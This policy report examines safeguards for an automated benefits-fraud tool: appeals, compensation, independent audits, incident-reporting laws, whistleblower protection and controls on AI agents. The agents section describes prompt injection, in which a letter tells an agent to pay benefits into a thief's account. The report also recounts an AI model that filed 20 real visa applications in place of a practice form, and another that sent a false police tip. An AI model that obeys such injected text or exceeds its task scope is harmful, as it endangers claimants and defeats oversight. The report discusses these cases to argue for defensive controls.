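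The claim that risk regulation neglects individual rights needs updating, because Kaminski was writing about a draft of the AI Act. The final version includes the right to an explanation, which BEUC had campaigned for. Kaminski also notes that EU data-protection law combines risk assessment with individual rights, so the two can coexist. In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2024) agrees that assessments often overlook differences between individuals, and also argues for individual rights. Kaminski's point about compensation still stands, since none of the three documents provides for it.

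The best reply is that individual rights also miss some harms. Kaminski acknowledges in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that AI harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, which makes them difficult to litigate. For example, the benefits tool wrongly flags 1,960 honest claimants who used an interpreter, but would flag only about 327 if it treated them like other honest claimants. A flagged claimant cannot tell from her own file that she is probably one of the extra 1,633, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) makes a similar point about injuries that people can demonstrate only statistically, and proposes group lawsuits as one answer.

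Robodebt supports this reply too. People won individual tribunal cases from 2016, but the scheme ran until 2019, and compensation came through a class action. Kaminski is right that managing risk in aggregate does not repair the harm that individuals still suffer, but an individual right to appeal would not have been enough either. An agency needs to monitor the whole system for faults, give individuals a way to get their money back, and use what it learns from each to improve the other.

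### What appeals can and cannot repair

Suppose the agency's overworked caseworkers approve every flag without reading the file, so all 4,900 wrongly flagged people lose their payments. If 20% of them appeal, the agency has 980 appeals to decide. At three staff hours each, this takes 2,940 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. Even if every appeal succeeds, 3,920 errors remain.

If the agency counted every flag as correct unless an appeal overturned it, it would conclude that 5,520 of its 6,500 flags, or 85%, were correct. The true figure is 24.6%. Appeals also won't uncover the 400 frauds that the tool missed, because people who receive fraudulent payments have no reason to appeal.

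Appeals can also misrepresent who is affected by errors. If only 10% of the 1,960 people who used an interpreter appeal, compared with about 27% of the other 2,940, the total is still 980. The interpreter group would then account for 40% of the errors but only 20% of the appeals. An agency that looked only at appeals would underestimate errors in the group least able to complain.

If fraudsters appeal at the same 20% rate, pausing the harm during appeals means the agency keeps paying 320 of them while it protects 980 honest people. But fraudsters may learn that an appeal keeps the money coming, and if all 1,600 appeal, the pause benefits more fraudsters than honest people. A short deadline would limit the loss, and the agency could later recover the money from anyone found to be dishonest. It could also refuse the pause where it has specific evidence of fraud besides the flag. With those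 limits the pause is worth having, because the agency can cope with a delay in recovering money much more easily than a tenant can cope with a month without it.

An appeal can restore a payment and produce a refund, but it cannot undo an eviction. Appeals are most valuable when the agency also uses them to find other errors. Suppose 392 of the 980 successful appeals, or 40%, come from people paid every four weeks, because the tool wrongly flagged an extra payday as hidden income. If the same share holds among those who did not appeal, another 1,568 people lost money the same way. The agency can find their files because it knows how often claimants are paid. Checking them at one hour per file would take 1,568 hours, compared with 4,704 if each person had to appeal.

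An error found on appeal must lead to a review of similar cases. Otherwise, the agency knowingly keeps money that it owes to people who were too ill, busy or frightened to ask for it. The agency should also check a random sample of cases that nobody appealed, since a review based on past appeals will miss faults that mainly affect people who do not complain.

### Model wording for notice, appeal and compensation

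The requirements below are based on BEUC's proposals that people receive explanations without having to ask and that refusals be quick and give reasons, and on the Australian settlement's choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The ban on counting compensation as income follows the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, which also covers income testing. Without this ban, a claimant could lose benefits because the agency had compensated her. An agency may need a change in the law to adopt the ban, and it should adjust the deadlines to its own workload.

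| Requirement | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Every letter that questions a claim or stops a payment must state whether a tool selected the claim, which facts led to the flag and how to appeal. | 50 randomly chosen letters, compared with the tool's logs |
| The agency must answer a request for further reasons within ten working days. If it refuses, it must give the legal ground. | A dated log of requests, with copies of every refusal |
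| A reviewer who had no part in the original decision must decide each appeal within 20 working days, and can restore the payment without anyone else's approval. | System permissions, decision dates and the share of decisions that reviewers changed |
| Payments must continue until the reviewer decides, unless a director records specific evidence of fraud other than the flag. | Payment records for all open appeals, and the director's written exceptions |
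| Within ten working days of finding an error, the agency must repay what it withheld and offer a fixed sum for the disruption. Claimants may instead seek a larger amount for proven losses, such as eviction costs. Neither payment counts as income for benefits. | Bank records, the register of claims and a dedicated budget |
| Reviewers must record the cause of every error. After five errors with the same cause, or one court or tribunal ruling against the agency's method, the director must find and recheck all similar cases within 30 working days, including those that nobody appealed. | The list of causes, the search used to find similar cases, and the refunds made |
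| Each quarter, an independent reviewer must reread 200 stopped claims that nobody appealed, half of them from claimants who used an interpreter. | The sampling method, the error rate for each group and the agency's response |

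## Outside review, incident reporting and protection for staff who object

The stop rule and the checks on claims that nobody appealed both rely on an independent reviewer to reread files. If that reviewer worked for the head of the fraud programme, every mistake they found would make their boss look worse. NIST would accept this arrangement, because Measure 1.3 allows internal experts "and/or independent assessors". Outsiders can also learn that a tool is failing if the agency has to report incidents, or if its staff can speak up without losing their jobs. NIST's framework is vague about reporting and has no protection for staff who speak up.

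### How independent a reviewer is

Every reviewer has some reason to go easy on the tool.

| Reviewer | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who did not build or buy the tool | Knows the work and can open any file | Shares a boss, and perhaps a fraud target, with the people under review |
| Internal audit | Reports to the head of the agency or its board, not to the programme | Depends on the agency for its budget, and may want to protect its reputation |
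| A paid outside assessor | Can compare the tool with others | Wants the client to hire it again, and may hope to sell advice on fixing the faults |
| A regulator | Can demand documents and order changes | May have approved the tool, or may fear political criticism |

Wei and Heim (2026) warn in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a regulator may avoid asking for incident reports if it thinks they will reflect badly on it.

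An outside reviewer who sees only what the supplier chooses to share may learn less than an internal reviewer with access to the system. The benefits agency should therefore secure the reviewer's access as well as their independence. It can also reduce a paid assessor's conflict of interest by letting a national audit office choose the firm, fixing the fee in advance and barring the firm from selling the agency anything else.

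### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed an assessment method for outsiders to use at any stage of a system's life. The assessor identifies people in six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to the people it affects, and asks them set questions about each stage of the work. The assessor also collects data, code and documents.

A scoring table describes four levels of practice for each subject, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate scores for process and outcome. The benefits agency might score well on process because it tests its tool on realistic claims, but badly on outcome because the tool wrongly flags so many people who used an interpreter.

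Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The others mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. Giving the lowest grade for insufficient access is a good idea because it prevents a supplier from avoiding a bad result by withholding its test data.

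The researchers tried the method on two real systems. A large private firm had already scrapped the first, a tool for labelling business documents. The researchers interviewed four of the firm's staff and learned that leaders had pushed for the tool to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people about it, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

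Staff turnover had left gaps in what both teams knew, and the housing model had been through three versions of its team. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can hold only one review, it should probably do so early, while people still remember their decisions and the decisions are easy to change.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then watched a ten-minute presentation of the method. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn, though some worried that different assessors would reach different judgements. A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom" any organization they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. One of the housing tool's users also struggled with the questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them.

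These tests show that structured interviews can reveal problems, but not that organisations then fix them or that two assessors would give the same grade. The researchers carried out the pilots themselves and interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the half of the method that judges outcomes is largely untested. Part of the funding came from NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services and could benefit if the idea were widely adopted. Still, the researchers cite earlier work finding that about two-thirds of comparable tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

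### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governments can require outside review when companies will not volunteer for it. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require it for AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

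The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe material breaches, assess the company's internal controls and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

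These rules are better than anything in NIST's framework, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not limit how many years it can keep the same one. Each developer also writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on these frameworks. If a framework defines dangerous abilities vaguely, the auditor may have little to test the developer against.

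The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends that version to state officials. DLA Piper notes that the officials have no explicit right to see the rest. This is a serious weakness because the audited company can decide what its regulator reads. A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

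The Illinois law would not cover the supplier of a modest fraud-screening tool, but the benefits agency can still copy its rules on fees, access and conflicts into the contract.

### Whom an organisation must tell, and how soon

An annual audit is too slow when a fault is already hurting people. Legislators have been more specific than NIST's Manage 4.3, which covers telling people about incidents and errors but names no authority and sets no deadline.

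| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Manage 4.3 | The organisation, if it adopts the provision | Incidents and errors | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental-rights law | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
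| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state government | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

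Article 73 is the only one of these laws that might cover the benefits tool. The table gives the time limits in the Act as adopted in 2024, but developers must report sooner if they have already established a link between the system and the harm. A wrongly stopped payment could count as a serious incident if it broke a law protecting fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. Developers have the duty to report under Article 73, so the Act separately requires deployers to tell the developer and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. In practice, none of this will apply to benefits tools before December 2027.

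The state laws deal with much rarer events. In Illinois, a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Deceptive behaviour by a model can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

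Two recent episodes would probably not have qualified. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

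A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report.

The benefits agency has the same problem. Suppose the tool's error rate rises to 8% on 1 March. The reviewer reports this on 10 April, and the agency tells its regulator 72 hours later. By then the tool has wrongly flagged more than 900 people. The agency would gain far more from rereading files every week than from cutting the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

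### The gaps that practitioners named

In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST published its report, IR 8621, in November. A NIST bulletin about the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas that need more work, including monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

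Unclear responsibility is probably the most urgent of these for the benefits agency. The supplier might assume that the agency is watching for wrong flags, while the agency assumes that the supplier would notice a fault. The contract has to specify who checks for wrong flags, who keeps the logs and who contacts whom about a problem.

NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to cyberattacks and to write recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction. According to NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, the recommendations will focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety", so harms such as a claimant's lost rent may not get much attention.

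In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a more detailed document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They ask organisations that train or test advanced AI agents to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are voluntary. They also cover near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

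### How other industries learn from mistakes

A pilot in the United States who lines up to land on the wrong runway and notices just in time can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish pilots. NASA guarantees anonymity and can offer some protection from penalties. It also publishes reports with the identifying details removed, so a pilot at another airline can learn that the two runways are easy to confuse.

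Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a non-regulator. They compared incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems are meant both to teach lessons and to punish wrongdoing, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. For example, a pilot who expects a fine is likely to keep quiet. Aviation therefore has several systems, and a separate board with no regulatory power investigates accidents.

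Reporting on medical devices relies more on legal requirements. US hospitals must notify both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration of deaths that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The agency publishes many of these reports in a searchable database, where a hospital can check whether a pump that failed on its wards has also failed elsewhere.

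AI has public databases too, such as the AI Incident Database, but they depend on voluntary submissions. Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that industry and government have not committed to them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society and usually cannot see a company's logs. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Illinois will publish anonymised, combined information about critical incidents each year from 2029, but this will not help anyone fix a benefits tool.

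This gap could affect many people. Suppose eight other agencies of the same size use the same tool, and it wrongly flags 1,960 people a year at each because they are paid every four weeks. If the first agency discovers the fault and tells nobody, the other eight will together wrongly flag about 1,300 more people every month. The supplier should have to warn all nine customers, because it is the only organisation sure to know who they are.

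Near-misses would help the agency find such faults sooner. If caseworkers catch nine in ten wrong flags, the agency has 4,410 near-misses a year to learn from. Suppose a new fault adds 20 wrong flags a month. Caseworkers will catch 18 of them, and only two more people will be investigated, which nobody is likely to notice. The 18 near-misses with the same cause would be much easier to spot, provided caseworkers write down why each flag was wrong.

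### Staff who object

Staff may know about problems that never appear in a log. An engineer at the supplier may know that the 94% figure came from an unrealistic sample, and a caseworker may know that colleagues approve flags without opening the files. NIST's framework encourages a "safety-first mindset" (Govern 4.1), but none of its 72 subcategories calls for protecting people who object.

ISO/IEC 42001 does more, as one of its controls calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system, and the accompanying guidance covers anonymity and protection from reprisals. But the employer runs the process and can exclude the control if it justifies doing so. An engineer fired for using the process could complain to the certification body, but the standard would not give her a right to sue.

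California's SB 53 lets covered employees who suffer retaliation go to court for an injunction and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois's Act also bans retaliation but does not let employees sue under it. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper.

Few employees qualify for protection. The Illinois Act covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and California uses a similar definition. In Illinois, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The Act protects reports to the Attorney General, the state's emergency agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper.

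| Person | Protection under the state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a frontier developer in California | Protected, and can sue |
| Safety researcher at a frontier developer in Illinois | Protected, but cannot sue under the Act |
| Safety researcher at a frontier developer in New York | None in the RAISE Act |
| Salesperson at a frontier developer | None, unless the job includes managing these risks |
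| Engineer at the benefits tool's supplier | None, because the supplier does not train frontier models |
| Caseworker at the benefits agency | None |

General whistleblower laws fill some of these gaps. US federal employees have legal protection when they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, so it protects far more people than the American AI laws do.

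Even so, the engineer might be unprotected if quoting the 94% figure was misleading but legal. Whistleblower laws mostly cover lawbreaking and serious danger, and a bad tool may involve neither. To address this, the agency can make the supplier promise not to punish anyone who reports a breach of the contract.

Illinois has one procedure that any organisation could copy. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them. The monthly updates would make it harder for a manager to ignore a complaint.

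### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

Independently rereading 200 flagged claims a month, at one hour per file, takes 2,400 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The agency could save money by having internal auditors reread the claims and asking an outsider to recheck 20 of the 200 each month without seeing the auditors' answers. At the tool's usual error rate, about 15 of those 20 flags would be wrong. If the auditors had been marking one wrong flag in five as correct, the outsider would expect to find about three such mistakes. The outsider's checks would take 240 hours a year and give the auditors a reason to be careful.

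It would also make better use of a small pool of assessors. Illinois requires its auditors to have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, and many of those experts have worked for the developers or may want to. The shortage is a good reason to train and license more auditors before 2028. A benefits agency would have only a weak reason to skip outside review because of it, since the agency mostly needs a statistician and someone who understands benefit claims.

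Companies also worry about their secrets. Illinois lets them forbid copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises, which should be enough in most cases. Legal liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could learn from a candid incident report exactly what a company knew and when. Aviation handles this by separating learning from punishment, and the benefits agency could promise not to discipline caseworkers who report their own mistakes. But it should not keep the facts from claimants, who may need them to get their money back.

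If the agency reported every wrong flag to its regulator, the regulator would receive 94 reports a week and would probably stop reading them. It makes more sense to require reports of serious harm and repeated faults, and let staff report anything else voluntarily.

### Model wording for review, reporting and staff protection

The requirements below apply Illinois's rules on fees, access and monthly updates to ordinary suppliers and public bodies. "The regulator" means whichever outside body oversees the agency, and the contract should name it.

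| Safeguard | Requirement | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | An assessor chosen by the national audit office must review the tool before launch and once a year. The fee must not depend on the result, and the assessor may not sell other services to the agency or supplier during the contract or for two years afterwards. | The contract, a signed declaration of interests and the full report |
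| Outside review | The agency and supplier must give the assessor the test data, logs and staff interviews it requests. If either refuses, the assessor must record "inadequate access", and the director of claimant protection must treat the review as failed. | A dated list of requests and refusals, and the director's decision |
| Incident reporting | The agency must tell the supplier and the regulator within 72 hours if it learns that an error contributed to an eviction or serious illness, that the tool has exceeded the 6% limit, or that five wrong flags share a cause. Flags that caseworkers caught in time count towards the five. | The incident log, showing when each fault began, when staff noticed it and when they reported it |
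| Incident reporting | The supplier must warn every other customer that uses the tool within ten working days, without identifying any claimant. | Copies of the warnings and a list of recipients |
| Staff who object | Neither the agency nor the supplier may punish a current or former employee or contractor for reporting, in good faith, a breach of the law or of these requirements, or harm to claimants. They may go straight to the regulator, and no confidentiality agreement may prevent this. | Employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and records of any later dismissal or demotion |
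| Staff who object | The agency and supplier must each run an anonymous channel, update the person who reported every month and show all reports to their most senior managers every quarter, leaving out any manager whom a report accuses. | A test report sent through each channel, dated updates and minutes of the quarterly meetings |

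## AI agents, bought-in models and changes after launch

The benefits tool produces a flag, and nothing happens to the claimant until a caseworker acts on it. Most AI worked this way in 2023, when NIST and ISO published their main documents. Since then, organisations have begun using AI that takes actions itself, often using a model that another company can change at any time. Staff can also get powerful AI tools without asking anyone. The 2023 documents mention some of these issues but specify few safeguards.

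### An agent that answers letters

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, acting through other programs. Suppose the benefits agency buys one to handle 50,000 letters a year from claimants. The agent reads each letter, finds the claim, updates the record and drafts a reply. If a claimant has changed banks, the agent can switch the payments to the new account.

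Small error rates add up over several steps. If the agent takes five steps per letter and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 5% of letters, or 2,450 a year, will involve at least one mistake. A thief could also write a letter containing instructions to the agent, such as to pay someone else's benefits into the thief's account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives both the letter and the agency's instructions as text, and may follow either.

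Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose its steps. An agency deploying an agent can restrict either one. Restricting the action-space is more reliable, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot redirect money even if it misreads a letter.

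### Permissions, approval, logs and stopping

The agency should start by giving the agent only the permissions it needs.

| Action | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Open only the claim that the letter is about | A faulty agent can then leak less |
| Change the language of future letters | Act alone | Staff can easily change it back |
| Reply to a claimant | Write a draft | The claimant may rely on what the letter says |
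| Change a bank account or phone number | Act after a caseworker approves | The agency may never recover money sent to a thief |
| Stop a payment | Nothing | Only a caseworker may decide this |

A phone number looks harmless, but a thief who changes it might receive the claimant's security codes.

Human approval works only if the agency uses it sparingly. If caseworkers had to approve all 250,000 steps a year, at one minute each, they would spend almost 4,200 hours, more than two full-time jobs, and would probably soon stop reading. If they approved only requests for a new bank account or phone number, and 2% of letters made one, they would have 1,000 requests a year and could spend six minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and suggests tracking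 how often staff override the agent and how quickly they respond. An agency could then spot a caseworker who approves every new bank account in four seconds, which is too fast to check them.

The payment system itself should enforce the approval. An instruction such as "always ask before changing a bank account" is only more text for the model, and IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" it. If the payment system rejects any change that a caseworker hasn't approved, the thief's letter fails even when the model follows its instructions.

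The agent also needs its own account. If it logged in as a caseworker, it would have all of that person's permissions, and the records would show that the caseworker had changed the bank details. A separate account lets investigators tell the agent's actions from the caseworker's, and lets the agency disable the agent without locking the caseworker out.

Logs should record what the agent read, which version of the model it used, what it did, who approved the action and what happened next. The agency should store them where the agent cannot alter them. Without reliable logs, the agency might be unable to explain to a claimant months later why their money went missing.

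Finally, staff must be able to stop the agent quickly. They can reasonably take one working day to switch off the benefits tool's flags, because caseworkers still read the files. But an agent working through a backlog at 20 letters a minute would process 9,600 in an eight-hour day. To stop the agent, the agency should disable its account, cancel any actions still waiting to run, find the half-finished ones and return to manual work. Staff should rehearse these steps before an emergency, because a rehearsal could reveal problems such as only one person having the right password.

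### What NIST, Singapore and the US bank regulator provide

None of NIST's 72 subcategories mentions permissions or a separate identity for agents, or approval for irreversible actions. The table compares NIST's text with Singapore's framework and one for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks.

| Safeguard | NIST framework 1.0 | Singapore | OCC |
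|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Document the intended scope (Map 3.3) | Limit tools and access, and avoid one "all-powerful" agent | Document permitted data, systems and actions |
| Separate identity | None | Give the agent its own identity and credentials | Covered in general terms by identity and access management |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Document how human oversight works (Map 3.5) | Require approval at significant checkpoints | Match human involvement to consequences and reversibility |
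| Logs | Monitor behaviour in use (Measure 2.4) | Log every action and who or what took it | Keep records that an auditor can check |
| Tested means of stopping | Have a way to deactivate the system (Manage 2.4) | Test that safety controls and human approval work | Document and test suspension for riskier uses |

Singapore's framework is the most practical of the three, partly because it contains real cases. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it, then let an agent handle some of them. The agent deals with 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

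Dayos was right to keep some work away from the agent, but it underestimates the risk in its lowest tier. It classes requests for access as fully reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample every two weeks. An engineer can withdraw access given to the wrong person, but that person may already have read the files. An agency that copies the three tiers should move requests for access to confidential files into the middle one.

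Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The OCC's framework, published in November 2026, uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for AI. It groups 16 components under six pillars, and two of the components appear twice.

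| Pillar | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
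| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

"Human control" here covers two arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. For the letters agent, a new bank account needs a human in the loop, while a human on the loop is enough for a change of language.

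The OCC also gives an example of how a bank may sort uses into risk tiers, based on their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Robodebt, which used a simple formula, supports this view.

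An examiner could use these components to ask a bank whether it has ever tested its way of suspending an agent. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). An examiner who found the answer unsatisfactory would have to rely on the bank's existing duties to operate safely and obey the law.

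NIST's November draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems focuses on agents and describes ways to reduce the damage. A security team could use it to plan tests of the letters agent, but NIST intends it mainly as a common vocabulary for later standards and guides. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

### Models that another company can change

The letters agent might run on a model that its supplier rents from a large AI developer. If the developer replaces that model, the agency's test results will no longer describe the system in use. Both the agency and the supplier may be unaware of the change.

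In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security. An agency would be foolish to refuse an urgent fix, but it needs to know about the fix so that it can repeat its tests.

NIST's provisions on suppliers tell the agency to manage this risk but give it no right to the necessary information.

| Provision | What NIST calls for | What the contract should add |
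|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | Policies on risks from third parties | Access to logs and full test results |
| Govern 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems | Enough notice to switch if the supplier withdraws the product |
| Manage 3.1 | Regular monitoring of third-party risks, with documented controls | Notice of every change, with a version number |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitoring of pre-trained models used in development | The same duties for the company that developed the model |

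Govern 6.2 also applies only to systems "deemed to be high-risk", and NIST does not specify who decides which ones are.

The agency's access to test results should include failures and the data behind the scores. Without these, it could not have seen what was wrong with the salesperson's 94% figure. The agency should also ask for a sample of the logs before signing, because a supplier that has never recorded which model version handled a request cannot produce that information later.

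A large AI developer may refuse to negotiate with a single benefits agency. The agency could then choose a supplier that runs a downloadable model on its own machines, where the model stays the same until the supplier replaces it. Or the agency could check for changes itself by having staff run the same 1,000 old claims through the benefits tool every night. If the tool normally flags 65 of them and one night flags 94, the difference cannot come from the claims. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so for the letters agent the agency would first need to repeat its test several times to learn how much the results normally vary.

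### Recording a baseline

NIST calls for monitoring a system in use (Measure 2.4) and documenting measurable improvements or declines (Measure 4.3), but it has no subcategory for recording a baseline of how the system behaves when it goes live. Chakraborty also found this weakness.

Suppose claimants who used an interpreter submit 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims a year, or about 833 a month. At launch, the benefits tool flags 21.2% of these claims. That rate then rises by 0.7 percentage points every month, while the tool's flag rate for everyone else and the number of frauds it catches stay the same.

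| Month | Interpreter claims flagged | Change since previous month (points) | Change since launch (points) | All claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 21.2% | – | – | 6.5% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 25.4% | 0.7 | 4.2 | 6.9% |
| 9 | 27.5% | 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.1% |
| 12 | 29.6% | 0.7 | 8.4 | 7.3% |

Chance alone would typically move the interpreter rate by about 1.4 points in a month, so a manager who compared each month only with the one before would see nothing unusual all year. The manager would notice the problem in month six by comparing each month with the launch figure and investigating any change of more than four points.

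By the end of the year, the tool has flagged about 455 extra honest people. If the agency had found and fixed the fault by the end of month six, the number would have been about 120. The stop rule would not have helped, because the tool's error rate for all honest claims reaches 5.9%, just under the 6% limit.

The agency should record flag rates for each group, the share of flags that are wrong, how often caseworkers dismiss a flag and how long they spend on each file. For an AI agent, it should also count each type of action. The first month of live use is a sensible period to measure, unless that month is unusual, such as the month after a change in benefit rates. The agency should also record software versions and settings.

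The nightly test on old claims can then help explain a change. If the tool still flags 65 of the 1,000 old claims but flags more new ones, the incoming claims have probably changed, perhaps because of a redesigned form. If it flags more of the old claims as well, someone has probably changed the tool.

Resetting a baseline after every update would hide a slow rise just as well as having no baseline. The agency should keep the original and add new ones beside it. A baseline only measures change, so it would not show that the tool was already treating claimants badly when they used an interpreter at launch.

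### AI that nobody registered

A caseworker might paste a long medical letter into a free chatbot on her own phone to get a summary. This would save her 20 minutes, but it would also send the claimant's medical history to a company that has no contract with the agency. She may also rely on a summary that leaves out the letter's most important sentence.

Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, but an inventory contains only what somebody has declared, and staff may be using other tools. It can also miss AI added to existing software without a new purchase, such as a summarising button in the agency's email software. None of the five frameworks that Salahuddin and colleagues reviewed addresses this problem.

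To find these tools, the agency can check network records for visits to AI services, scan work computers for installed programs and browser extensions, and search expense claims for subscriptions. It can also survey staff anonymously. Suppose network records show that 48 of the agency's 400 caseworkers visit chatbot sites from work computers, but 120 say in the survey that they use chatbots for work. If they are telling the truth, at least 72 of them use chatbots in ways that don't appear in the network records, probably on their phones.

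Blocking the websites would push more of this use onto phones. It would be better to find out what staff need, offer an approved tool that meets that need and explain which data they must never paste anywhere else. The agency should promise not to punish staff who disclose their use, or they will not answer the next survey honestly. It should also limit its monitoring. Network checks need to show which services staff visit, but rarely what they type.

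Unapproved agents need a firmer response, because an agent running on a caseworker's computer might be able to do anything the caseworker can. One example is OpenClaw, a free agent that people control through chat apps. IMDA advises against installing it on work or personal devices that hold sensitive data. The agency should block unapproved agents from computers that have access to claimants' records.

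### Extending the frameworks or writing separate rules

Supporters of extending existing frameworks argue that agents mostly make familiar risks worse. Banks already have rules on fraud, privacy and suppliers, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. A NIST profile on agents could build on work organisations have already done, and NIST could update it without a new law.

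A separate rule for agents also needs a definition of "agent", which can go out of date. If the rule covered only agents built on language models, it would not apply to a simple script that stopped payments.

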